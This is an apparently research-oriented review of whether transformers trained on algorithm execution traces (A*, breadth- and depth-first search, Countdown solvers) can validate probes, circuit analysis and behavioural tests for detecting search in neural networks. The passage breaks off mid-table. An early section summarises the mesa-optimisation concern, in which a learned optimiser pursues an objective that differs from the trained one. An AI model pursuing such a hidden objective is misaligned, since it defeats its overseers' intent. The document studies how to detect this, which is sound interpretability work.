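# Models Trained on Search Traces as Test Cases for Methods that Detect Search in Neural Networks

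## Search, lookup and the tools for telling them apart

A search algorithm solves a problem by trying possible steps, evaluating them and keeping the ones that look best. Researchers have recently trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to write out the steps of such an algorithm before giving an answer. Other researchers have built methods meant to detect search inside ordinary neural networks. The trace-trained models might show whether those methods work, because a known search algorithm generated their training data.

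The methods exist because it is hard to tell from a good plan alone how a model produced it. The model may have compared several plans and kept the best, or it may have trained on so many similar problems that it can produce a good plan directly, without comparing any.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how good a chess move is, using about 15 billion move ratings from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. Their model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no explicit search during play. Memorised positions cannot explain this result, since the model solved 95.4% of the test puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle boards also occurred in the training data. The program around the network uses it to rate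 every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, which amounts to a comparison one move deep. But each rating comes from a single run of the network, and playing strength alone does not show whether the network computes replies and counter-replies during that run.

*Search* means generating candidate steps or plans, evaluating them and choosing among them while solving the problem. *Heuristic lookup* means producing an answer from learned associations without comparing candidates for the problem at hand. Lookup in this sense can be very sophisticated and can handle positions the model has never seen.

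The border between search and lookup is blurry in places. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that people rarely search by listing complete solutions. A chess player may first look for threats that any good plan must deal with, and only then look for moves. A network could do the same, and a researcher looking for moves would then miss its candidates because they would not resemble moves.

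### Why the difference matters

Much of the interest in detecting search comes from work on learned optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone do not make a system an optimiser under this definition. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimising. A trained network might likewise be only a product of optimisation, or it might run an optimisation of its own, in which case Hubinger et al. call it a *mesa-optimiser*.

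Hubinger and colleagues worry that a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the one that training rewarded. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, an agent that has learned to search for routes to red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Search makes this worse than an ordinary error because the agent can make new plans for situations it never met in training. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming a link between search and having a coherent objective, and that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

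They also give a reason to expect search in varied environments, in the form of a toy model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of instance, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a fixed budget P of optimisation to spend. Giving the model the ability to do x units of search at run time uses up c(x) of the budget. The remainder goes into tuned heuristics, and training must spread it over all N kinds. Each instance then benefits by

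(P − c(x))/N + x.

If c rises at an increasing rate, the best x is where one more unit of search takes N units of training effort, so a larger N favours more search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable simplifications. It also leaves out the computation needed to run the search each time.

The computation that search requires is central to the opposing case. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that training may favour control instead, as in a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. The essay allows an exception for domains such as randomised mazes, which have too few regularities for a shortcut to replace search. Detecting search is attractive because someone who finds the search process might then be able to read off the goal behind it, but *searching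 for searching for search* concludes that the project is so conceptually fraught that it may not be worth pursuing.

### Three search algorithms on one graph

Hand-written algorithms are the uncontroversial examples of search. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) credits breadth-first search to Moore in 1959, A* to Hart and colleagues in 1968, and depth-first search to Tarjan in 1972. All three find a path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with connections between them.

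Take six towns joined by one-way roads, each with a cost:

- S to A costs 1, and S to B costs 4.
- A to C costs 1, and A to D costs 2.
- B to G costs 4, and D to G costs 2.

The task is to get from S to G. Town C is a dead end. The two routes that work are S–A–D–G, with a cost of 5, and S–B–G, with a cost of 8.

*Depth-first search* follows one branch to its end before trying another. If it takes roads in alphabetical order, it goes from S to A to C, gets stuck, backs up to A, and continues through D to G. It finds the lower-cost route here by luck, since it would have stopped with the route that costs 8 if it had tried B first. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) notes that backing up also uses memory, because the algorithm must keep track of partial paths.

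*Breadth-first search* explores towns in order of how many roads they are from S. It first finds A and B, which are one road away, then C, D and G, which are two roads away. It reaches G through B and returns S–B–G, the route with the fewest roads but the higher cost.

*A\** takes costs into account. For each node n it keeps g(n), the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of a complete route through n. Expanding a node means finding every node reachable from it in one step. The *open list* holds nodes that have been found but not yet expanded, and the *closed list* holds nodes that have been expanded. A* repeatedly expands the open node with the lowest f.

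Let h be 4 for S, 3 for A and B, 2 for C and D, and 0 for G. The run then goes as follows.

| Step | Node taken | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 4 + 3 = 7 | S |
| 2 | A | C: 2 + 2 = 4; D: 3 + 2 = 5; B: 4 + 3 = 7 | S, A |
| 3 | C | D: 3 + 2 = 5; B: 4 + 3 = 7 | S, A, C |
| 4 | D | G: 5 + 0 = 5; B: 4 + 3 = 7 | S, A, C, D |
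| 5 | G | B: 4 + 3 = 7 | goal reached |

A* expands C unnecessarily because the estimated cost through C is low, but it never expands B. It can safely ignore B because h never overestimates the remaining cost, so any route through B must cost at least 7, and A* already has one that costs 5. An h that never overestimates is called *admissible*, and this property guarantees that A* returns a lowest-cost route.

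The *search state* consists of the two lists, their nodes' g and h values, and a note of how the algorithm reached each node. It contains everything A* needs to choose its next step. An *execution trace* records the algorithm's steps as a sequence of tokens.

Textbooks call h a heuristic, so its use in A* can be confused with heuristic lookup. A* uses h to rank candidates that it then compares, whereas lookup does not compare candidates.

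### Where a transformer could search

A transformer takes as input a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or symbols such as the name of a town. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*, which in a language model ends in a prediction of the next token. The surrounding program adds that token to the sequence and starts another pass with the whole sequence as input, including the model's own earlier output.

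This design lets a model search in two places. *Internal search* happens in the activations and is not written out. In *written search*, the model emits each step as tokens and reads it back from the text before producing the next. A model doing written A* could emit the rows of the table above one at a time, and each pass would only need to find the lowest f and write the next entry.

Internal search is much more limited because information moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers caps the number of consecutive steps the model can take for any one prediction. NicholasKees and janus add that layers do not share weights, so an evaluation routine learned in layer 5 cannot run in layer 9 unless training produces a second copy there. They take this as a reason to doubt that transformers search by explicitly listing and scoring many states.

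How much fits under the cap depends on the algorithm. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) compares strategies on a star graph, in which k branches of length m leave the start and the goal lies on one of them. With five branches of length six, breadth-first search needs six consecutive steps but must follow five branches at once. Depth-first search may need up to about thirty steps. Tracing back from the goal takes six steps along a single path, and *The Depth Ceiling* rates it the most efficient strategy. Tracing back is also hard to classify under the definitions, because every node on the way back has only one predecessor, so the model solves what looks like a search problem without ever comparing two candidates.

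A transformer can look ahead more than one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction for depth-first search in which a transformer with k layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, so six layers give 9 steps and ten layers give 129. It also proves that training on suitably curated examples of written reasoning can reach this construction. Models that write out their search need fewer layers. In experiments for *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a three-layer model learned to continue depth-first traces at every graph size tried, although it had more difficulty with larger graphs.

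A single model can also combine search and lookup. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that moving search into the output may free a model's forward pass for other operations. They also warn that written reasoning sometimes has little to do with how a model reaches its answer, so written search steps alone are weak evidence that the model used search to reach it.

### Probes, circuit analysis and behavioural tests

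A *detector* is any method that researchers use to decide whether a model searches. Three families dominate.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. For A*, the fact might be whether town B is currently on the open list. The best-known probes for look-ahead were trained on the transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays strongly even without the engine's usual external search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Jenner and colleagues trained probes that predict the third move of the best line (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) from activations computed while the network is choosing the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Pal and colleagues could predict the most likely tokens four positions ahead from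 some layers of the language model GPT-2. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus also point out that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the network may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot decode.

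*Circuit analysis* tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out a computation and to confirm their role by interfering with them. In activation patching, a common technique, the researcher runs the network on a problem and on a slightly altered version of it, copies some activations from the altered run into the original run, and measures how far the output shifts. Another technique, ablation, sets a component to zero. In Leela, patching the squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the chosen move, and so did cutting the attention link that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Such interventions give stronger evidence than a probe can, because they test what the network uses. However, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, objects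 that the chess work isolates particular mechanisms without explaining the whole learned algorithm.

A network can also have a working look-ahead mechanism that doesn't decide its output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these positions, though somewhat weaker than usual. They then used *steering*, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Steering Leela away from its late-layer preference for safe moves recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Even if a detector correctly reported look-ahead in these positions, inferring Leela's move from that report would give the wrong answer.

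In a *behavioural test*, the researcher changes the problem in a way that should affect a searching model and a lookup model differently, then observes the model's answers. On the map above, raising the cost of the road from D to G from 2 to 6 makes S–A–D–G cost 9, so the best route becomes S–B–G, which costs 8. A model that compares routes should switch, but one that has learned to associate this map with the route through A may not. Such tests are easy to run and need no access to activations. However, a lookup model with enough associations could also switch, because one of them could respond to a high cost on the last road. Hubinger and colleagues define search by internal structure, so switching routes does not establish that a model searches.

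Eberle and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whether a path through a small tree of rooms was valid. In the smaller model, they took the pair of rooms with the most similar activations at each layer and treated the resulting sequence as the model's steps. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence, and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model matched no better. They conclude that the models' internal patterns do not line up neatly with classical search. This may well be right, but the comparison assumes that each layer corresponds to one step and that the most similar pair of rooms marks the connection the model is considering. A model that searched in some other format would have produced the same poor match. The conclusion cannot be checked, because there is no independent record of what the models were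 doing.

All of these detectors are hard to validate on an ordinary model because researchers have no independent way to know whether it searches. To measure a probe's false alarm rate, they need a model that certainly does not track an open list, and to measure its miss rate, they need one that certainly does. To check a proposed circuit, they need a known algorithm to compare it with. To validate a behavioural test, they need two models that score alike on ordinary problems but reach their answers differently. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the altered problem separates search from lookup or merely hard problems from easy ones. Eberle and colleagues recommend graph navigation because the classical algorithms provide a verifiable standard there, but that standard establishes only what breadth-first search would do on a given graph. Ground truth for a detector has to be a fact about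 the model, established without using the detector. Trace-trained models could supply this because someone chose the algorithm that generated their training data, though inferring a model's mechanism from that data requires a separate argument.

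## How models are trained on the written steps of a search

To make a trace-trained model, a researcher generates many random problems, runs an ordinary search program on each one, logs its steps as a sequence of tokens, and trains a transformer to continue each problem with the log and then the solution. For comparison, the researcher usually also trains an *answer-only model* on the same problems and solutions without the logs.

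In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to A*, using mazes and Sokoban puzzles. They use the name Searchformer only for a later version of their model, which they trained further to write shorter traces.

### From a maze to a sequence of tokens

To make a maze, Lehnert and colleagues turned a random 30–50% of a grid's cells into walls and picked a random start and goal. They then ran A*, using as h the *Manhattan distance*, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. They kept a maze only if its shortest path was at least as long as the grid's width or height. They also rejected duplicates, so no test maze appeared in the training data.

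While A* runs, the program logs two kinds of event. It writes `create` when A* adds a position to the open list, and `close` when A* moves a position to the closed list to expand it. Four tokens follow each word: the position's x and y coordinates, then its g and h values. The letter c before the g and h values distinguishes them from the coordinates.

The paper's example is a 3-by-3 maze with the start at (0,2) and the goal at (1,0), where each step adds 1 to the path length. The trace has nine events.

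| Tokens | What A* does | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `create 0 2 c0 c3` | Adds the start, with 0 steps taken and at least 3 to go | (0,2) |
| `close 0 2 c0 c3` | Expands the start | empty |
| `create 0 1 c1 c2` | Adds the start's only neighbour that is not a wall | (0,1) |
| `close 0 1 c1 c2` | Expands (0,1) | empty |
| `create 0 0 c2 c1` | Adds a neighbour of (0,1) | (0,0) |
| `create 1 1 c2 c1` | Adds another neighbour of (0,1) | (0,0), (1,1) |
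| `close 0 0 c2 c1` | Picks (0,0) over (1,1) and expands it | (1,1) |
| `create 1 0 c3 c0` | Adds the goal | (1,1), (1,0) |
| `close 1 0 c3 c0` | Picks the goal over (1,1) and stops | (1,1) |

The plan comes next: `plan 0 2`, `plan 0 1`, `plan 0 0`, `plan 1 0`. A final token then ends the sequence. The plan goes through (0,0) because A* found the goal while expanding (0,0). The trace takes up 45 tokens and the plan 12.

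### What the trace leaves implicit

The trace has no tokens for the comparison that selects the next position. After A* adds (0,0) and (1,1), both have g + h = 3. A* must compare them and apply a tie-breaking rule, but the trace records only the result, `close 0 0`. The same happens just before the end, when (1,1) and the goal tie at 3. In a large maze, the open list might hold dozens of positions with different sums, and for each selection the trace would still record only the position A* chose.

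A model that writes A* traces can't do all of its searching in the written trace. After it writes `close`, the next token is already a coordinate of the chosen position, so any comparison of the open positions has to happen in its activations.

The trace omits several other things:

- It never lists the open positions. A reader has to work them out by finding every position with a `create` event and no later `close` event.
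- It doesn't name the position from which A* reached a new one. This is easy to recover, since every `create` event belongs to the most recent `close` event.
- It omits neighbours that A* considers and rejects. Expanding (0,1) means looking at (0,2) again, which is already on the closed list at a lower cost, and A* passes over it without a log entry.
- It has no token for checking whether a position is the goal.

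The plan also leaves out some of the computation. A* builds the plan by following links back from the goal, but the sequence lists it from start to goal. At each fork, the model must therefore pick the branch that leads to the goal without first writing out the route backwards.

### Training and the first results

Lehnert and colleagues used a transformer with two parts. An *encoder* reads the prompt, which describes the maze, and a *decoder* writes the response. The response is the trace followed by the plan for a trace-trained model, and just the plan for an answer-only one. Training adjusts the model to make each token of the correct response more probable given the prompt x and the correct tokens before it. For a response y of m tokens, counting the token that starts it, the loss is

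−(1/(m − 1)) · Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ, x), with i running from 1 to m − 1.

Dividing by the length keeps long responses from dominating training. Within a response, the loss weights trace tokens and plan tokens equally. Since full responses were on average about ten times as long as plans alone, most of the training signal came from predicting the trace. During training, the model always continues from the correct trace, but at test time it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

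The maze models had 15, 46 or 175 million parameters, with 6, 8 or 9 layers in each part. Lehnert and colleagues trained all of them from scratch, so none of the models' abilities came from earlier training on ordinary text. The researchers repeated most experiments five times.

The two datasets came from two versions of A*. The deterministic version always breaks ties and orders neighbours in the same way, so each maze has only one correct response, and a single wrong token counts as failure. The trace-trained models gave the correct response for more than 90% of the test mazes, with responses thousands of tokens long. If errors were independent, a 90% pass rate on 2,000-token responses would correspond to about one wrong token in 19,000.

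This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a transformer can reproduce A*'s steps, not just text that resembles them. On those mazes, the model's output matches A*'s exactly, including every choice whose reason isn't written in the trace.

The same test is less fair for comparing the models with answer-only ones. In the 3-by-3 maze, the route through (1,1) is just as short as the one through (0,0), but an answer-only model that found it would fail because A*'s tie-breaking rule picked the other route. This may explain some of the answer-only models' failures.

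The randomised version of A* avoids the problem. It breaks ties and orders neighbours at random, so many responses are correct, and the model learns to produce a range of them. Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 responses per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path. The trace-trained models still solved more mazes than the answer-only models, especially with small training sets and large mazes. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, even the smallest trace-trained model outperformed much larger answer-only models. However, this score measures only the plan, so a response with a good plan would count as a success even if its trace were nonsensical. *Trace validity*, meaning whether the written steps obey A*'s rules, must therefore be measured separately.

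The gap was much narrower on Sokoban. A 7-by-7 puzzle with two boxes could produce a trace of almost 100,000 tokens, but Lehnert and colleagues kept only sequences of at most 10,000 tokens because of memory limits. This presumably favoured puzzles that A* solves in fewer steps. The results on 200 test puzzles were as follows.

| Parameters | Training | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
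| 45 million | answer only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | trace and answer | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | answer only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | trace and answer | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 747 million | answer only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The two models with 175 million parameters come close to the matched pair needed to validate a behavioural test, since they solve almost equally many puzzles and only one of them writes out a search. But the experiments scored only outputs, so they don't show whether the models reach their answers differently. Lehnert and colleagues believe they do, because trace-trained models can carry out extra computation when a problem needs it, while answer-only models must learn direct correlations between problem and plan, many of them spurious. That would explain why answer-only models need more data. However, an answer-only model with nine layers in each part could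 still be doing some internal search.

### Several solvers in one training set

A model trained on A* maze traces has one algorithm to learn. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead mixes twelve search strategies in one dataset. Its task is Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The targets range from 10 to 100, and each problem has four numbers because five would have made some traces 60,000 tokens long.

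All twelve strategies are forms of breadth-first or depth-first search with one of two heuristics. The heuristics measure how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from either the target or the nearest factor of the target. The breadth-first solvers keep only the best one to five branches at each expansion, which gives ten strategies across the two heuristics, and depth-first search adds two more. Only about 57% of the 500,000 traces reach the target, and the model also trains on the traces that fail.

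The traces look more like English than the maze traces do. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) includes a short one in the same format, written by a depth-first solver that has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The solver first computes 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 3 + 10 = 13 and then 10 − 3 = 7, writing "No Solution" after each. It then writes "Moving to Node #0" and returns to the original three numbers. After 2 × 3 = 6 leads to two more dead ends, it tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5, and adds them to get 10.

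The format puts into words much that an A* trace leaves out, including the current numbers, the target, the test of each final result and every return to an earlier node. But Gandhi and colleagues left out the heuristic, its values and the decisions to discard branches. They reasoned that a model would be more likely to form its own internal versions of operations missing from the traces, and that later training could then improve those versions.

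The omitted heuristic still affects the order of the text. In a breadth-first example with target 18 and the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44, the solver writes down five first moves and then visits them in a different order. It starts with the move that leaves numbers whose sum is closest to the target, and the sums for the five moves are 72, 88, 88, 112 and 112 away, in the order visited. None of these distances appears in the trace. However, the solver next visits 30 and 12, whose sum is 24 away, before 24 and 6, whose sum is only 12 away, and neither published heuristic formula would rank them that way. A researcher probing for the heuristic would be safer logging its values from the solver's code than recomputing them from the text.

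Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these traces. They trained a comparison model on the same 500,000 problems, using only the steps of a correct solution for each. After the same number of training steps, the trace-trained model solved 51.27% of new problems whose targets had appeared in training, and the comparison model solved 25.73%, even though the traces included only about 285,000 correct solutions and the comparison data included 500,000. The trace-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the solvers that produced its training traces, partly because it had to do its own arithmetic and made about two mistakes per trace.

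Training on traces from a mix of solvers makes it less certain which strategy the model learned. Gandhi and colleagues tried to identify the strategy by measuring how much the states the model visited overlapped with those each solver visited on the same problem. The highest average overlap was 0.57, with depth-first search using the sum heuristic, and the lowest was 0.27. They conclude that the model doesn't predominantly use any one strategy. But a model that imitated the mixture perfectly, following one solver on one problem and another on the next, would also show no dominant strategy, so the averages can't distinguish it from a model that blends the solvers into something new.

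Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity from part of their experiment. They trained 54 transformers from scratch in the same format: 18 on breadth-first traces, 18 on depth-first traces and 18 on an even mixture. The problems came from the same distribution, and the depth-first traces returned to earlier nodes nearly four times as often. On a common set of 2,000 problems, the breadth-first models averaged 47.0% and the depth-first models 52.1%. The absolute scores call for some caution because the evaluation problems overlapped with the training data. Still, the models are well suited to testing whether a detector can tell one search algorithm from another, because they share an architecture and were trained on similar problems but different search traces.

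### Snapshots in place of a log

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a solver's intermediate steps before either of these designs, in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*. The agents learn by imitating an expert, which in the maze experiments is breadth-first search. Each time the search expands its frontier, the program saves a picture of the whole maze that marks which cells the search has visited and which move led into each. Once the search reaches the goal, it traces the route back to the agent and marks those cells as "backtracked". The agent then makes the move recorded at its own cell.

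The model is a convolutional network, a type often used for images, that learns to turn each picture into the next. At test time, it starts from a new maze and takes each output as its next input until it has marked the agent's cell as backtracked. In 32-by-32 mazes, networks that learned to directly predict the expert's move failed on every new layout, despite nearly 100% accuracy on their training mazes. Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on new mazes for the network that imitated the search. They trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on 10.

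In Yang and colleagues' maze experiment, the pictures include every cell the search visited, useful or not. Lehnert and colleagues say that Procedure Cloning predicts only the optimal sequence of states and actions, whereas their own model also learns the failed paths. Their description of Procedure Cloning doesn't fit the mazes, but it does fit Yang and colleagues' experiment on small video games, where the model saw only the best line of play that a search had found.

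The more important difference is that each picture contains the whole search state, while an A* trace records only changes. The network needs only the latest picture to produce the next, but a model trained on A* traces has to reconstruct the open list from everything it has written so far. If a detector found the open list in that model's activations, it would have found something the model had to assemble. The same finding would be trivial in a network that receives the search state as input.

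### Labels available at each step

The solver is an ordinary program, so it could log whatever a researcher needs to score a detector, but the published formats include different information. In the table, "inferable" means a reader can work out the label from the training sequence alone.

| Label | A* traces of Lehnert and colleagues | Countdown traces of Gandhi and colleagues | Maze pictures of Yang and colleagues |
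|---|---|---|---|
| Node chosen | Written, as a `close` event | Written, as "Moving to Node" and the current numbers | Not singled out; each picture adds a whole layer of cells |
| List membership | Inferable from `create` and `close` events | Inferable for the nodes written down; depth-first traces omit branches still waiting, and discarded branches never appear | Visited cells written; the frontier is inferable by comparing pictures |
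| g (cost so far) | Written | No cost in the game; the number of operations used is inferable | Inferable from the picture in which a cell first appears as visited |
| h (estimated cost to go) | Written | Absent, though it affects which branches survive | None; breadth-first search doesn't use one |
| Dead end | Inferable when no `create` event follows a `close` event | Written as "No Solution" when a final number misses the target | Not marked |
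| Backtrack | Not marked; a jump to an older open position is inferable | Written as "Moving to Node" with an earlier node's label | "Backtracked" marks the route traced back from the goal, not a retreat from a dead end |

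## What a known training algorithm does and does not establish

The labels above come from the solver's log, but a detector examines the transformer that learned from such logs. The log shows which positions A* had on its open list at each step. It can't show whether the transformer keeps an open list at all. A researcher who scores a detector against these labels is relying on an argument with four premises:

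1. The model's traces obey the rules of the taught algorithm.
2. A model that writes such traces computes the algorithm's search state, such as A*'s open and closed lists.
3. The model's answer depends on that computation.
4. A detector that works on trace-trained models also works on ordinary models.

Researchers can test premise 1 by checking traces against A*'s rules, and premise 4 by trying detectors on other models. Later sections cover this evidence. Premises 2 and 3 are about inferring a model's mechanism from its text, and reading more traces won't settle them.

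### The program, the output and the weights

Someone who trains a model on A* traces knows from the setup only that A* generated the training data. They still have to measure whether the model's output obeys A*'s rules, and detectors are meant to work out what the model's weights compute.

Lehnert and colleagues write that including the intermediate steps trains their model to imitate A*'s computation. Their results show that the model reproduces A*'s output, which is consistent with imitating the computation but doesn't establish it.

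Experiments with planetary orbits show how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, its predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best fitted them changed from one subset of the data to another.

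This is only indirect evidence about how the model predicts orbits, since it shows how the model adapts to a new task. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the method of prediction depends on how much of the past the model can attend to. With a long history of positions, their transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve. When they restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it computed gravitational forces instead. The same physical law generated the data in both cases.

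A* traces give a model more guidance than orbits do, because a trace includes g and h at every step, while a list of orbital positions doesn't include the forces. But a trace omits the comparison that selects the next node, and a model could make that selection in several ways.

Compiled models avoid this problem. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates a human-readable program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what the weights compute. They can lose that knowledge if they train the model further. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's (1 is a perfect match), even though the training also rewarded matching the original layer by layer.

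A researcher could try to find out which algorithm a trace-trained model learned by analysing its weights, but then the ground truth for testing detectors would itself come from a detector. The analysis also might not give a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations of the whole network, and both scored perfectly on a strict intervention test.

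Measurements inside a network can still settle narrower questions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two four-unit networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. Input-output trials at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many are run, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This works because the researchers know exactly which two mechanisms they are comparing. To do the same for a trace-trained model, researchers would first have to specify the alternatives to A*.

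### Three models that could write the same trace

Imagine three models that all write perfectly valid A* traces, so that premise 1 holds for each.

The *table model* has stored a complete trace and plan for every maze it will be given. Given a maze, it finds the entry and copies it out. A* searched these mazes when the researcher made the training data, but the model compares no alternatives when it solves them, so it does neither written nor internal search. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a similar example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences, but they think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

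A model cannot store a complete table of responses for realistic mazes. A 10-by-10 grid with 30 walls has about 3 × 10²⁵ possible layouts, even before counting the choices of start and goal, and Lehnert and colleagues' test mazes did not appear in the training data. A partial table is more plausible. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes pure memorisation as a limiting case, in which the model's complexity grows with the amount of data instead of with the complexity of the underlying rule, and adds that real systems often mix memorised cases with real regularities. A trace-trained model might have stored responses to common arrangements of walls and compare open positions only for unusual ones. The right label could then change from one maze to the next, or even from step to step.

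The *reciting model* computes a route while it reads the maze, before it writes the first trace token. It then writes a valid trace that ends in that route and gives the route as its answer. It may well keep track of the open list in order to write the trace, so premise 2 can be true of it. But premise 3 is false, because the model would give the same answer without the trace. The written steps don't determine the route, so the model does no written search. It does internal search if it found the route by comparing several routes in its activations, but not if it used learned associations.

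A model trained on search traces could plausibly recite a search without using it to find the answer. Lehnert and colleagues' answer-only models solved most of their Sokoban puzzles, so a transformer can often find a plan without writing out a search first. If a model were only reciting, a probe could correctly detect the open list, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the answer came from it.

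Random tie-breaking provides a check for recital. In the 3-by-3 maze, a model trained on randomised A* should write some traces that reach the goal through (0,0) and some that reach it through (1,1). The random draw happens outside the network, when the surrounding program samples a token from the network's output probabilities, so the network can't determine in advance which way the trace will go. If both kinds of trace occur and the plan consistently follows the branch taken in its own trace, the model can't have fixed the route beforehand. Lehnert and colleagues ignored the traces when they scored the randomised models, so their scores don't test for recital.

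The *stepwise model* works out A*'s next entry from the text so far and writes it down. Its activations don't represent a route while it does this, and it gets its answer from the finished trace. Its search consists of the whole series of passes, so it does written search but no internal search. Before it can write the coordinates after `close`, the model has to compare the open positions in its activations. This comparison is one step of the written search rather than a separate search inside the pass, because earlier passes generated those candidates and wrote down their g and h values.

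| Imagined model | Computes the search state | Answer depends on it | Written search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table model | No | No | No | No |
| Reciting model | Possibly, to write the trace | No | No | Only if it compared routes before writing |
| Stepwise model | Yes, as far as each step needs it | Yes | Yes | No |

Li and colleagues propose conditions for saying that a network has a model of the world, and three of them help show what evidence premises 2 and 3 would need. They call an internal model *learned* if an equally simple function couldn't read it from the network's input. The g and h values of the latest position fail this condition because they are already in the text. An internal model is *emergent* if a simple function couldn't read it from the output. The identity of the next position fails this condition if the researcher looks just before the model writes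 it. An internal model is *causal* if it affects what the network does.

The open list is a better target for a probe because the trace never states it explicitly. But a reciting model might also track it, so testing premise 3 requires changing the stored list and checking whether the answer changes as it would under A*.

### One trace can fit several algorithms

A model shown to be stepwise may still be stepping through a different algorithm from the one that generated its training data.

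Every position in the 3-by-3 trace has f = 3, so A* uses its tie-breaking rule both times it has more than one position to choose from, first picking (0,0) over (1,1) and then the goal over (1,1). The trace therefore gives no evidence that anything compared f values.

Other algorithms expand the positions in the same order. *Greedy best-first search* ignores the cost so far and takes the open position with the lowest h. It also needs a tie-breaking rule to choose (0,0) over (1,1), since both have h = 1, but it then takes the goal without one because h is 0 there. On this maze, greedy search explains the trace slightly better than A* does, because it leaves less to tie-breaking. Depth-first search also gives this order if it takes neighbours in the order the trace lists them, going to (0,0) and then to the goal.

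Breadth-first search doesn't fit the trace, assuming it stops when it expands the goal, as A* does, and not when it first finds it. It would close (1,1), which is two steps from the start, before the goal, which is three steps from the start, but the trace never closes (1,1). The g and h values in the trace don't narrow down the algorithm any further, because a program can log numbers that it doesn't use.

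The map of six towns used earlier to introduce the algorithms has the same weakness. If ties are broken and neighbours are visited alphabetically, A*, greedy search and depth-first search all expand the towns in the same order. Raising the cost of the D-to-G road from 2 to 6 and lowering h for town B from 3 to 2 makes their orders differ. The estimates remain admissible, so A* still finds a lowest-cost route.

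| Algorithm | Order on the original map | Order on the altered map | Route on the altered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | S, A, C, D, G | S, A, C, D, B, G | S–B–G |
| Greedy best-first | S, A, C, D, G | S, B, G | S–B–G |
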